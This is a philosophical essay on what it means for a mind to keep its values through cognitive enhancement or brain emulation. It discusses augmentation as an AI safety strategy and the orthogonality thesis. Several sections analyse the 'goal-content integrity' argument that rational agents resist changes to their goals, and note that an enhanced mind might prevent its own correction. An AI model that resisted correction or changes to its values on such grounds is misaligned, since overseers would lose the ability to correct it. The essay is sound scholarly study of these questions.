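# What counts as keeping the same values through cognitive enhancement

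## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Cognitive enhancement is any intervention that raises a mind's capacity to learn, remember or reason. A mind that becomes much more capable will act differently, and it may care about different things. The problem of value preservation is to say which of these changes are compatible with the mind keeping its values. Moral philosophers face this problem when they ask whether education has improved a person or merely altered her. AI safety researchers face it when they consider proposals to make a trustworthy mind far more intelligent and then rely on its judgment. Below, *the original* means the mind before enhancement, and *the enhanced mind* means the mind after it.

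Whether someone keeps the same values is a different question from whether they remain the same person. Someone who loses her faith is the same person with different values, and a pupil may carry on a dead teacher's values without being the teacher. Proving that an enhanced mind is the same person as the original would therefore not show that it still cares about the same things.

### Values, beliefs and wants

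To value something is to care about it in a lasting way that shapes what one plans, notices and regrets. A person values honesty if she tends to tell the truth even when lying would benefit her, feels shame when she lies, and would defend honesty to someone who questioned it. These signs usually occur together. When a man praises honesty but lies daily, people disagree about which sign determines what he values, and much of the disagreement about enhancement stems from this.

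A person cares about a final value for its own sake and about an instrumental value as a means to something else. A father may value a drug because he believes it cures his daughter, and he ought to stop valuing it if he learns that it does not. Losing an instrumental value is therefore not, by itself, evidence that an enhancement has gone wrong. But people often do not know which of their values are final. A woman who has always kept her promises may never have asked whether she does so because promises are binding or because breaking them usually hurts someone.

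Beliefs differ from values in what counts as a mistake. Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), imagined a shopper with a list and a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list does not match the basket, the list is wrong; if the shopper's list does not match, he has put the wrong things in the basket. Beliefs resemble the detective's list and values the shopper's. Decision theorists build the same separation into their mathematics. They represent what an agent wants by a utility function U, a numerical ranking of outcomes, and what it believes by probabilities P. The expected utility of an action a is then

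EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

with the sum running over the possible outcomes o. An agent that picks the action with the highest expected utility can reverse its choice because P has changed, with U exactly as before.

Human minds may not divide cleanly into values and beliefs. *HIA and X-risk part 1*, a 2025 essay in favour of human intelligence amplification (making people much smarter), argues that even values depend on understanding. If so, improving people's beliefs will sometimes change their values.

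Passing wants count for less than values. A dieter who craves cake late at night does not build plans around the craving and would not miss it if it went away. A want does not become a value just by lasting, since a smoker may crave cigarettes for thirty years and wish throughout that he did not. An enhancement that removed such cravings might leave a person's values unchanged, or even make it easier to act on them.

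### Enhancement and emulation

Coffee and schooling provide mild cognitive enhancement. Enhancement is radical when the result far exceeds any human level, which nobody has yet achieved in a person. Ordinary biological differences in ability give some reason to expect side effects. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe a common variant of the COMT gene that is associated with better working memory. The gene's protein breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex, where more available dopamine is associated with better memory. But dopamine also affects motivation and reward, so an engineer who adjusts it to improve memory cannot assume that only memory will change.

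A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that brain would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from a simulation, which need only match the brain's outputs. An emulation must produce those outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate her style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it will most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. Similarly, a simulation could reproduce every opinion in the diary and still choose differently from the writer in a situation she never described, and enhancement puts a mind in many such situations.

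No one is close to emulating a person. Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing brain models, from worm to human, on ten dimensions and found none that scored highly on all of them. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) report a complete wiring map of a male fruit fly's nervous system, which has over 166,000 neurons, and say that modeling the 86 billion in a human brain is out of reach. The startup Eon Systems announced in March 2026 that it had "uploaded" a fly brain. Two weeks later, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, a preprint showed a network based on a worm's wiring steering a digital fly's body, so lifelike movement is weak evidence of a faithful copy.

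Copying a brain could lose some of the person's values before any enhancement begins. A wiring map records how many connections run between two neurons, but not the exact strength and delay of each one (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). Linssen and Koene add that connections missed in the reconstruction could erase or distort memories. To catch such faults, they propose testing an emulated person on a wide range of skills and measuring how closely her behaviour matches the biological original's. This test suits copying, where any difference is a defect, but enhancement is meant to produce differences, so applying the test there requires deciding which ones are allowed.

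### Who needs a criterion

The answer matters to anyone considering her own enhancement and to the people who depend on her. Its most ambitious use is in AI safety. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom describes a strategy he calls augmentation, which starts with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and raises its intelligence, so that nobody has to design good motives from nothing. An emulation of a trusted person is a natural candidate. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that partial progress in this research would speed up dangerous AI, but it grants that a true human emulation could make itself more intelligent and then prevent an AI catastrophe. *HIA and X-risk part 1* expresses a similar hope that very intelligent biological people would work out how to make advanced AI safe.

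Both hopes depend on the values surviving enhancement. An emulation that has rebuilt its own mind will prevent the catastrophe only if it still wants to, whether the enhancement happened all at once or in small steps that it approved one by one.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that the safety case for emulations is weak, partly for reasons of time and money. The author expects artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, to arrive before human emulation. The author also roughly estimates, with help from the AI model Claude, that running one emulated person would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Augmentation would then work only if everyone else held back from improving ordinary AI, which the author thinks is unlikely without a global moratorium. These objections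 would hold even if enhancement left people's values unchanged. They are limited to the near term, because the analysis sets aside any longer-term role for emulations.

The remaining objection in the LessWrong analysis bears directly on values. Antidepressants alter emotional processing, and a single change in the COMT enzyme measurably affects how people think. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for how its neurons change over time might therefore be recognizable as the original person but have an altered personality, as if after long exposure to a drug. Making someone substantially smarter is a far larger intervention than these, and the analysis predicts that its effects would be harder to interpret than changes to an artificial system whose builders control the design. This is a reasonable ground for caution, but the evidence is indirect. Drugs and genes change people without giving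 them reasons. Greater reasoning ability might do the same, or it might change people mainly by letting them see better arguments, and the comparison with drugs doesn't show which is more likely.

### The case of Mira

Mira is an imaginary researcher who exists as an accurate whole brain emulation. She gives a tenth of her income to poverty relief and always keeps her promises. Engineers then improve her reasoning far beyond any human level. Afterwards she funds work on the suffering of insects, and she breaks promises when keeping them would do harm. When her colleagues ask what has happened, she says she now sees what she cared about all along. This conduct would have appalled her if they had described it to her before the enhancement.

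One explanation is that Mira has learned new facts. Suppose she always wanted to relieve as much suffering as she could, in whatever creature it occurred. Suppose also, with made-up figures, that a thousand dollars spent on poverty relief relieves 10 units of suffering, and the same amount spent on insects relieves 500 units if insects can suffer. While she gives insect suffering a probability of 1 in 100, the insect work has an expected yield of 0.01 × 500 = 5 units, so she gives to poverty relief. After she studies the evidence and raises the probability to 1 in 5, the expected yield is 100 units, and she switches to the insect work without any change in her utility function. She would also have switched if her estimate had stayed at 1 in 100 and she had begun to count each unit of insect suffering twenty times as heavily, so her donations alone don't show whether her beliefs or her utility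 function changed.

She may instead have drawn better inferences from her old values, without learning anything new about the world. Perhaps she kept promises because people rely on them and suffer when they are broken. That reason doesn't support keeping a promise when doing so hurts everyone it affects, but the original never reasoned that far, and "always keep your word" was a useful rule for a mind that could not think through each case. Mira claims roughly this when she says "all along". The claim fails if keeping her word was a final value for the original, because inference alone cannot lead from caring about promises for their own sake to breaking them whenever they do harm.

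Mira's colleagues may fear that the enhancement corrupted her by dulling the unease that used to make her keep her word, and that she now uses her greater intelligence to justify breaking it. Intelligence gives limited protection against this. *HIA and X-risk part 1* is confident in the benefits of greater intelligence, but it concedes that even very smart people can talk themselves into false beliefs, though it also holds that self-deception is harder about matters that are near and concrete. A corrupted Mira could sincerely say that she now sees what she cared about all along. Such corruption is a case of value drift, a change in final values that the original person had no reason to accept.

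The last possibility is moral discovery. It presupposes moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. In this case the enhanced Mira has discovered that insect suffering matters, though nothing in her old values implied it. Whether she has kept her values depends on how we describe the original Mira. She has kept them if the original wanted above all to do what is right, whatever that turned out to be, but not if the original cared about the poor and about keeping her word, since the enhanced Mira has given up both.

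Nothing forces one explanation on both changes. New facts might account for the donations and corruption for the promises.

### Two errors and five criteria

Anyone who judges Mira by a criterion can make two kinds of error. A false pass accepts a mind that has lost its values, and a false fail rejects a mind that has kept them. If Mira is corrupt and her overseers pass her, they give authority to someone with Mira's memories and reputation but different aims. If she has only reasoned better and they fail her, they may restore an earlier version from a backup, removing the mind that understood Mira's values best. For an augmentation project, a false pass is usually worse, since a much more intelligent mind may be able to prevent its own correction. A patient who wants a failing memory strengthened may have more to fear from a false fail. A rule that fails every mind whose choices have changed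 at all will give few false passes, but it will also fail people who have merely learned something.

A criterion can be wrong about whether Mira kept her values only if there is a fact about whether she did. If the ordinary notion of a value is too loose to settle her case, two criteria can give different answers without either being wrong, and choosing between them is partly a decision about what is worth protecting.

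There are five competing criteria for whether a mind has kept its values. The most conservative requires unchanged dispositions, so the enhanced mind must still tend to choose and feel as the original did in the same conditions. Reflective endorsement requires that the mind still approve of the values after thinking about them. Under a third criterion, values survive a change that came about legitimately, for example through evidence and argument, but not one that came about through damage or manipulation. Idealized extrapolation compares the enhanced mind's values with those the original would hold if it knew more and reasoned better, by a specified standard of "better". Moral realists can propose fidelity to moral truth, by which a mind that was trying to value what is really good counts as keeping its values when it comes closer to doing so.

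## First criterion: the same dispositions to choose

The first criterion requires an enhanced mind to keep the original's dispositions, meaning its lasting tendencies to choose and feel. A person can have a disposition that she never acts on. For example, someone who has never been asked to keep a secret can still be disposed to keep secrets, because she would keep one if asked.

### The case for judging by dispositions

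Other people depend on what a person tends to do. A lender whose borrower keeps the money gains nothing from the borrower's sincere respect for honesty. If Mira's colleagues put her in charge of a budget because she always kept her word, they were relying on that tendency and would be hurt if she lost it, whatever her reasons.

Observers can also record a mind's dispositions without relying on what it says about itself. Before the enhancement, Mira's overseers could write that if she has promised a report by Friday and a more useful project comes up, she finishes the report. That record doesn't depend on how she later explains herself. This helps when the mind being judged argues better than its judges, since a corrupted Mira could defend her broken promises very persuasively.

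A further reason comes from the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended a modest conservatism. He held that people have reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when they could replace it with something more valuable. For example, a town may reasonably keep its crooked medieval bridge after an architect has offered a finer one. If a person's devotion to her promises is valuable and has a history in her life, she has some reason to keep it rather than replace it with a better devotion.

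Cohen's reason can be outweighed, and it covers only what is worth having, so it gives nobody a reason to preserve his cruelty. Defenders of enhancement have also used it to support their case. For example, a surgeon who finds meaning in skilled work might learn that her hospital plans to replace her with robots. If drugs steadied her hands and improved her concentration, she might keep the work she values. She would be changing herself to conserve something, and some of her dispositions would probably change too. Cohen's premise therefore supports protecting what people care about, which is a looser requirement than keeping every disposition unchanged.

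### Same conduct, different values

The crudest form of the criterion is sameness of behaviour. Consider a donor with £100 who wants to relieve as much suffering as she can. She believes that charity A relieves 10 units of suffering per pound and charity B relieves 5, so she gives to A. After enhancement she reads the evidence better and concludes that A relieves 2 units per pound and B relieves 8, so she switches to B. Her utility function, which simply counts units of suffering relieved, has not changed. By her new estimates, she would have relieved 600 fewer units if she had kept giving to A. Sameness of behaviour is therefore not necessary for keeping one's values.

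We should expect a more intelligent mind to make different choices even if its goals are the same. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue. A person would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue to know exactly where it would move. The stronger a player is, the harder its individual moves are to predict, but the more confident the person can be that it will win.

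A second donor starts out like the first and also gives to A. Her enhancement leaves her wanting only a good reputation, and A is the charity her neighbours admire, so she keeps giving it £100 every year. She no longer cares about suffering, even though her giving hasn't changed, so behaving the same way is not sufficient for keeping the same values either.

A defender of the criterion can answer that dispositions cover more than conduct, because they include what someone would do in situations that never arise. If the second donor had the chance to give anonymously, she would keep her money, and the original donor would not. This answer handles most cases of this kind, but it leaves one gap. Heathwood's *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019) separates two senses of wanting. In the merely behavioural sense, a person wants something if she is disposed, for whatever reason, to try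 to get it. In the fuller sense, she is genuinely attracted to it. Heathwood uses the distinction to say which desires bear on well-being, but it applies here too. Engineers might take a donor who has stopped caring where the money goes and install a compulsion to give in every situation, anonymous or not. She would pass a test of dispositions to choose. To detect that she no longer cares, the test would have to include dispositions to feel, which are harder for anyone else to observe.

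The first donor also has a defence, because she kept one of her dispositions, which is to give to whichever charity she believes will relieve the most suffering. This description includes her beliefs among the conditions that trigger her choice, so the criterion now requires her choices to depend on her beliefs in the same way as before, even if the choices themselves change. Decision theorists can state this requirement precisely.

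### Fixed utilities, improving beliefs

On the refined version of this criterion, a mind keeps its values if its utility function U stays fixed while its probabilities P improve. By this test, the first donor keeps their values and the second does not, which is the right result.

Two minds can have "the same U" even if their utility functions differ in zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. A mind with the function 3U + 7 therefore makes all the same choices as a mind with U. But ranking outcomes in the same order is not enough. Suppose the original person values rescues by the number of lives saved, and must choose between saving 50 people for certain and a 60 per cent chance of saving 100. The gamble is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60, so she takes it. Suppose the enhanced mind values rescues by the square root of that number. It still ranks saving 100 above saving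 50, and saving 50 above saving none. But the certain rescue is now worth about 7.1 and the gamble 0.6 × 10 = 6, so it chooses the certain rescue. On the refined version, this new caution is a change of values, even though the mind might describe it as better judgment about risk.

The list of outcomes also matters. If the first donor's utility function had included "money reaches charity A" as good in itself, her switch to B would have required a change in that function or a strong enough reason to outweigh that good. The refined version works only after someone has separated what the original person valued for its own sake from what she valued as a means.

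This criterion is attractive mainly because it allows unlimited learning. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis gives some reason to think a mind could learn without limit and keep the same dispositions to choose. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposes that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from means to ends, so he can leave open whether a fully rational being would have to care about morality. If he is right, greater intelligence of this kind does not by itself force a mind's utility function to change. But the thesis concerns what is possible and does not guarantee that a particular enhancement procedure would preserve a mind's goals. Bostrom warns that an emulated person's goals could easily become corrupted during uploading or later enhancement.

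### Whether rational agents protect their goals

The refined version would be easier to satisfy if minds protected their own utility functions. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems would tend to do this. *Instrumental succession*, a later article on the transfer of agency to AI, explains that by "drive" he meant a tendency or disposition, not a conscious urge. Bostrom calls the same tendency goal-content integrity. He expects it because an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) repeats the usual example that if an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible comes to want as few as possible, there will probably be fewer paperclips.

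To apply this reasoning to the donor, suppose she will give away £1,000 a year for ten years. Her gifts will relieve 8 units of suffering per pound if she goes on caring about suffering, but only 2 if she comes to care about reputation instead. By her present utility function, staying as she is yields 80,000 units and changing yields 20,000, so she refuses the change. Her later self might be delighted with its reputation, but that delight adds nothing to either total.

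The result depends on which utility function the agent uses to score the future. The donor scored all ten years by what she wants now. An agent that scored each year by what it would want in that year would have a strong reason to become something that wants very little, since its wants would then be easy to meet. However intelligent they are, agents like the donor resist changes to their goals, while agents of the other kind welcome some of them. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives the strongest form of the argument about agents like the donor, which is that an agent fixated purely on maximizing its utility function would never choose an action it predicted would alter that function.

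Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose, so it is too strong to say that agents never do. An agent might adopt keeping agreements as a final goal so that partners who can inspect its goals will trust it. It might want to please or frustrate other agents who care what its goals are. It might already want to become a different sort of agent, for example a compassionate one. And storing part of its utility function might use more resources than that part is worth. If keeping a clause uses resources worth 1 unit, and the clause has a one in a thousand chance of making a difference of 500 units, its expected value is only half a unit, so the agent does better to delete it.

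J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* adds a stranger exception, an imagined agent whose only goal is to press the left of two buttons as many times as possible. Pressing the left button changes the agent's goal to pressing the right one, and pressing the right button changes it back. The agent therefore can't press the left button even once without losing its goal.

Gallow also asked how much goal protection to expect from an agent whose desires are unknown. He spread probabilities over all possible utility functions and worked out which choices the resulting agents would make. He found a bias towards preserving desires, which supports Bostrom's view. But the bias guarantees little, because it only makes some choices more likely than even odds would suggest. So it may give some reason to expect a mind to try to keep its goals, but much less reason to rely on its doing so.

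Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires goal preservation. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom appeal only to means-rationality, since their claim has to cover agents with any ends. An agent is means-irrational if it has an end and fails to take the means that the end requires. Suppose the donor wants on Monday to relieve suffering, takes a pill that night that makes her want only reputation, and gives to A on Tuesday. On Monday she has not yet failed at her old end, and on Tuesday she takes good means to her new one, so she never fails at an end while she has it. Southan, Ward and Semler do not predict that agents will drop their goals, and they allow that keeping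 a goal can be useful. They deny only that dropping a goal is in itself a mistake about means.

Critics reply that the donor makes her mistake on Monday night, when she decides to take the pill. She still wants to relieve suffering then, and she can see that the pill will prevent much of that relief. Southan and colleagues accept that destroying something one will need later is normally irrational. They make an exception when that thing is the goal itself, because a person who has given up a goal no longer has that goal to fail at. The critics answer that a person is irrational as soon as she doesn't take the means to a goal she has, even before she fails to achieve it.

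The critics have the stronger argument for agents that maximize expected utility. On Monday night the donor faces two options, worth 80,000 and 20,000 units by her utility function at that time, and under standard decision theory picking the smaller is a mistake when she makes the choice. Southan and colleagues have a stronger case if a goal is more like an intention, which binds a person only while she has it. Someone who planned to learn the oboe and lost interest has not reasoned badly. Much of the dispute is therefore about what a goal is, and the refined criterion fits the critics' view because it treats values as a function that scores the whole future.

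Another reply is that the donor might be irrational over Monday and Tuesday taken together, even if she is not irrational at any moment on either day. Andreou (2023) examines the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment within it. A writer who takes every day off never finishes her book, yet she may be unable to point to a day on which this was a mistake. The comparison is imperfect, because the writer wants to finish the book throughout, while by Tuesday the donor no longer wants what she wanted on Monday.

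Enhancement would be risky even if Bostrom were entirely right, because the dispute is only about changes that an agent makes knowingly. A faulty procedure may alter an agent's utility function even if the agent never chooses to alter it. People may also fail to protect their own goals. Bostrom observes that humans often seem happy to let their final values drift, and suggests that they often do not know precisely what those values are.

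### Human values as a test

The refined version assumes that the original has a utility function to preserve, but human choices give reason to doubt this. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people how to respond to a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group could save 200 for certain or take a one in three chance of saving everyone, and 72 per cent chose the certain option. A second group was offered the same options, worded as 400 people dying for certain or a one in three chance that nobody would die, and only 22 per cent chose the certain option. If the two groups were alike, at least half of such people would change their answer when the wording changed.

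No utility function defined on the number of survivors reproduces that pattern. A mind that saw through the wording would give the same answer both times, so in one case or the other it would depart from many people's existing dispositions. Requiring unchanged dispositions would therefore require it to stay confused. The refined version avoids that absurdity but gives no way to tell which of the two answers expressed what the person valued.

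Circular preferences raise the same difficulty more sharply. Suppose a man prefers teaching to law because it is more worthwhile, law to carpentry because it pays better, and carpentry to teaching because it leaves his evenings free. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to rate teaching above law, law above carpentry, and carpentry above teaching. If enhancement makes him consistent, it must reverse at least one of these preferences. He could end up with the ranking teaching, law, carpentry; or law, carpentry, teaching; or carpentry, teaching, law. Each ranking reverses exactly one preference, so counting reversals gives no reason to call one ranking his real values and the others a change.

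Gaps in a person's preferences are easier to deal with than contradictions. A woman may be unable to rank life as a nun against life as a painter, and an extra £1,000 a year for painting may not change that. If she had thought the two lives exactly equal, the money would have made her prefer painting, so her values seem to contain no ranking of the two, not even a tie. We can represent her with a set of utility functions, some of which rank the nun's life higher and others the painter's. The criterion can then allow an enhanced mind to settle on any function in the set, and rule out only enhancements that reverse a preference shared by every function. This repair is sensible, but it means that two enhancements of the same woman could lead her into opposite lives and both count as preserving her values.

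Some values also fit the limits of the mind that has them. A man may care about giving each of his friends his full attention, which he can do because he has six. After an enhancement that lets him attend fully to ten thousand people, does the old value call for ten thousand friendships, or for particular loyalty to the six? His former choices fit both, because he never had to distinguish them. Someone who loves the struggle of a hard crossword has a comparable problem once no crossword is hard. Nothing need have damaged his love of a struggle, but he can no longer meet the conditions in which he used to act on it. (When a mind's new picture of the world drops the very concepts in which it stated a value, the trouble goes deeper.)

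Some people, such as the donor who counts units of suffering, are consistent enough in some part of their lives for the refined version to work. For most people, it gives firm answers about only some of their values, and an engineer who required a complete utility function before starting would have to invent much of it.

### Mira under both versions

Mira fails this criterion because she no longer acts as the original Mira did in the same outward circumstances. That result is useful to colleagues who relied on her word. But she would fail whether she had been corrupted or had merely learned that insects probably suffer, and in the second case she would fail even though she had kept her values.

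Under the refined version of this criterion, her donations are compatible with her having kept the same values if she has changed only her beliefs about insects, but not if she has begun to give their suffering more weight.

Mira can care about keeping promises for its own sake and still break some of them. Suppose the original Mira's utility function gave each kept promise the same value as relieving 80 units of suffering. She would have kept every promise if none seemed likely to cause that much harm. The enhanced Mira, who foresees consequences better, might discover that keeping a certain promise would cause 100 units of harm, and break it without any change in her utility function. But she would still keep a promise that caused only 10 units. If she now breaks promises whenever keeping them does any harm at all, she no longer gives promise-keeping any weight of its own, and she has lost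 a final value.

The enhanced Mira could still pass if the original never gave promises that weight and kept her word only because broken promises usually hurt someone. The original's horror at the idea of breaking promises is some evidence against this, though people can also feel horror at breaking a rule they first adopted because it was useful. Or the original may never have settled whether promises mattered to her in themselves. Her values would then fit several utility functions, some with the weight and some without. The enhanced Mira would have settled on one of these, so on the refined version she would have kept her values. A colleague who had acted on the original's word, relying on her to keep it, could still fairly complain.

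## Second criterion: continued approval on reflection

The second criterion, reflective endorsement, protects only the dispositions a person still approves of after thinking about them. A smoker who wishes he did not crave cigarettes has two lasting dispositions that conflict, and a rule that protects every lasting disposition has to protect the craving as well as the wish.

### Wanting to want

The usual starting point is Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will* alongside his own reply. Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, such as take a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or lack some first-order desire. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients, while being determined never to take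 it. Frankfurt was most interested in a stronger attitude, which he called a second-order volition. A person has one when they want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. The doctor has no such volition about the craving, because he wants to feel it but not to act on it.

Frankfurt illustrated the difference with three addicts who have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates it and fights it, and when he gives in he can say that a force other than his own made him do it. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to renew it if it faded. The last addict, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, has no view about which of his desires he should act on. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but his distinction also applies to enhancement. If engineers removed the craving from all three men, the unwilling addict would lose nothing he endorsed,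 the willing addict would lose something he cared about, and the wanton had no values about it to lose.

In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) added that caring about something involves wanting to keep wanting it. A man who idly wants to flick away a crumb would not mind if the wish vanished, but a woman who cares about her music treats fading interest as a lapse and tries to revive it. If Frankfurt is right, this commitment to continuing to care explains why people would mind losing their values.

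His account identifies which motives are a person's own at a given time, but not whether she had them before, since someone can fully endorse values she acquired last week. To use it as a test of preservation, we have to decide whether the original or the enhanced mind must do the approving, and explain why approval should have any authority.

### Why approval should carry authority

Watson doubted that desires about desires have any special authority. Suppose Mira wants to keep a promise, wants to break it, and wants the desire to keep it to win. She might care as little about the third desire as about the other two, and a fourth desire to support it would only raise the same question. Frankfurt had foreseen this regress and answered that a decisive commitment settles the matter at every higher level. Watson replied that if the commitment is only a refusal to go on asking, it is arbitrary.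 If it is something more, then the authority comes from the commitment rather than from the levels of desire.

Watson proposed looking instead at what a person judges worth doing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing anything good in it. For Watson, the player's values are roughly the aims and principles that he would say, in a calm and honest moment, make a life good and defensible. On this account, approving of a value means judging it worth having, which is different from having another desire.

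*Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) traces Frankfurt's later attempts to answer Watson. Frankfurt compared a person examining her desires to someone checking a sum, who can reasonably stop when her results agree and she has no reason to think another check would disagree. He later described the stopping point as satisfaction, which means having no inclination to change one's condition. By his 2004 lectures, he considered a person wholehearted when the desire she acts on is the one she wants to act on and no higher-order desire opposes it.

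This stops the regress, because wholeheartedness is an absence of conflict and needs no further desire to support it. It explains authority less well. When two checks of a sum agree, their agreement is evidence because the sum has a right answer and independent checks are unlikely to make the same mistake. It is unclear what agreement among a person's desires would be evidence of. Frankfurt also allows that people may accept their motives in "weary resignation", so a mind could be wholehearted about values it does not think well of.

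Wholeheartedness is also a poor sign that enhancement has left a person's values intact. Consider a woman torn between a job abroad and staying near her ageing father. If engineers deleted her concern for her father, she would become wholehearted about the job but care about less than before. Feldman and Hazlett's *In Defense of Ambivalence* denies that wholeheartedness is an ideal, because ambivalence sometimes contributes to a person's wellbeing. A test of approval should therefore allow an enhanced mind to remain divided where the original was.

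### Mira before and after

Suppose the original person has to approve in advance. Mira's colleagues accurately describe to her what the enhanced mind will value and do, and she accepts or rejects it. As we already know, the description would have appalled her, so on this version of the criterion the enhanced Mira has not kept her values. The attraction of asking in advance is that the values at stake are the original's, and the enhancement has not yet changed the mind that judges them.

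But being appalled is a first reaction, and the criterion asks for reflection. If the colleagues also showed her the evidence about insect suffering, she might come to approve of the new donations while still rejecting the broken promises. Her verdict depends on how much she is told and how much of it she can follow. (Whether an original can judge a mind it cannot yet understand is a problem in its own right.)

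Advance approval can also be too permissive a test. An original who says "I trust whatever I shall come to think" has approved of every outcome, including corruption. Another might be tired of her scruples and ask the engineers to remove them. Her approval would not show that she had kept her values, because one of her final values would be gone.

If only the enhanced mind has to approve, Mira's donations and her broken promises both pass, because she has thought about them and stands behind them. This version relies on the better reasoner, and it does not penalize people for learning things their earlier selves would have refused to hear. Suppose a man has always wanted to be fair but grew up believing that women should not vote. Before his education, he would have rejected the person he became, even though that person takes fairness more seriously. Afterwards he approves, and he seems to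 have kept his deepest value. The problem is that Mira would approve just as sincerely if enhancement had corrupted her, as her colleagues fear.

Mira's change fails again if both the original and the enhanced mind must approve, because the original objects. This test can also give a different result from one that requires only advance approval. Suppose the original Mira is persuaded that unease distorts her judgment, and she agrees to an enhancement that will dull it. After studying what has happened since, the enhanced Mira concludes that the unease had been alerting her to damage to other people's trust, which her calculations left out, and she wishes she had kept it. That change passes if only the original must approve, but fails if the enhanced mind must approve too.

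The double requirement is the strictest, so it produces the fewest false passes and the most false fails. That makes it suitable for an augmentation project, where a false pass is worse than a false fail. It works much less well for the man who wanted to be fair, because his education would not meet the requirement.

### Being glad afterwards

The case for trusting the enhanced mind's approval resembles the common practice of deciding what to do by predicting what we will later be glad we did. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires*, Harman (2009) gives the example of choosing between working on a paper and going to a film. She expects that if she works, she will be glad tomorrow that she did, so she concludes that she should work. She argues that this pattern of reasoning, though it seems good here, fails in other cases, even when the later gladness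 is reasonable.

One of Harman's cases is close to enhancement. In peacetime, a woman considers joining the Army Reserves. She likes her habit of challenging authority and does not mind what others call her laziness. Service would make her tougher and more respectful of authority, and she would come to value those traits, so she can predict that she would be glad she joined. Harman denies that this prediction shows the woman should join.

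Harman sets aside cases in which people are glad of a choice because they are mistaken. A drug might warp someone's perceptions so that she made terrible choices and was happy with them, or an expedition might produce misleading evidence that it had been worthwhile. Gladness of either kind is poor evidence that the choice was good. Harman's argument concerns people whose gladness involves no such mistake. A fourteen-year-old girl who has a child will probably love the child and be glad she had it. She can reasonably feel this while admitting that her life would have gone much better if she had waited.

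Harman's most contested example is a couple deciding whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant, which would enable him to hear. If they decline, his deafness will help form his character, and they can expect to love the adult he becomes and not wish him different. Harman thinks this later preference would be entirely reasonable, but she also thinks the parents should choose the implant, which she acknowledges is controversial. She explains that they do not yet have their later reason for being glad, because when they choose they do not yet love that adult, just as the girl does not yet love her child.

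Harman calls the principle under attack Reflection for Desires. It holds that if a person reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, and expects to be no worse informed and no worse at evaluating things then, she should have that preference now. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible because beliefs always aim at the truth, which does not change from one day to the next, so a person can treat her better-informed later self as an expert. Reasonable preferences have no such fixed target, because they depend partly on whom a person loves and what she has become.

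Strong approval is no more reliable than mild approval. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is only just coping. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. Yet she would be intensely glad of the child if she had it, and only mildly glad to have been prudent if she did not.

Later gladness is still sometimes good evidence. In the case of the paper, Harman should work because working is the better choice, and she will be glad for the same reason. The evidence is weaker when something else would explain the gladness. One explanation Harman lists is that a person cannot identify with who she would otherwise have been. This may well be true of the enhanced Mira. To wish the change undone, she would have to want to return to a mind that could not follow her present arguments, and she might refuse whether or not her values had survived.

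Harman asks whether a choice was right, not whether someone's values stayed the same. The Reserves might be the right choice for a woman even if they would change her values. But Harman's cases show that a well-informed and reasonable person can be glad of a change even after losing something important, so later approval doesn't show that nothing important was lost.

### Approval that the change itself produces

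Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) describes adaptive preferences, using the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. A person with an adaptive preference has stopped wanting something because she cannot have it, and is unaware of the process that changed her preference. Elster contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to be content with what is available. A woman whom the law bars from university may come to believe that she would never have enjoyed studying. She sincerely approves of her life, but her approval is a result of being barred, so it is not evidence that she lost nothing.

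Enhancement could produce sour grapes by putting things a person used to value out of reach. If nobody can keep up with the enhanced Mira in conversation, she may decide that friendship was overrated. But an observer should not be quick to assume this. Harman notes that the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to dismissing deaf people's preference for their own lives as sour grapes, and Harman herself does not think the preference rests on any mistake. Before calling Mira's indifference to friendship sour grapes, we would need evidence that the lack of available friends caused it, and disliking her conclusion is not such evidence.

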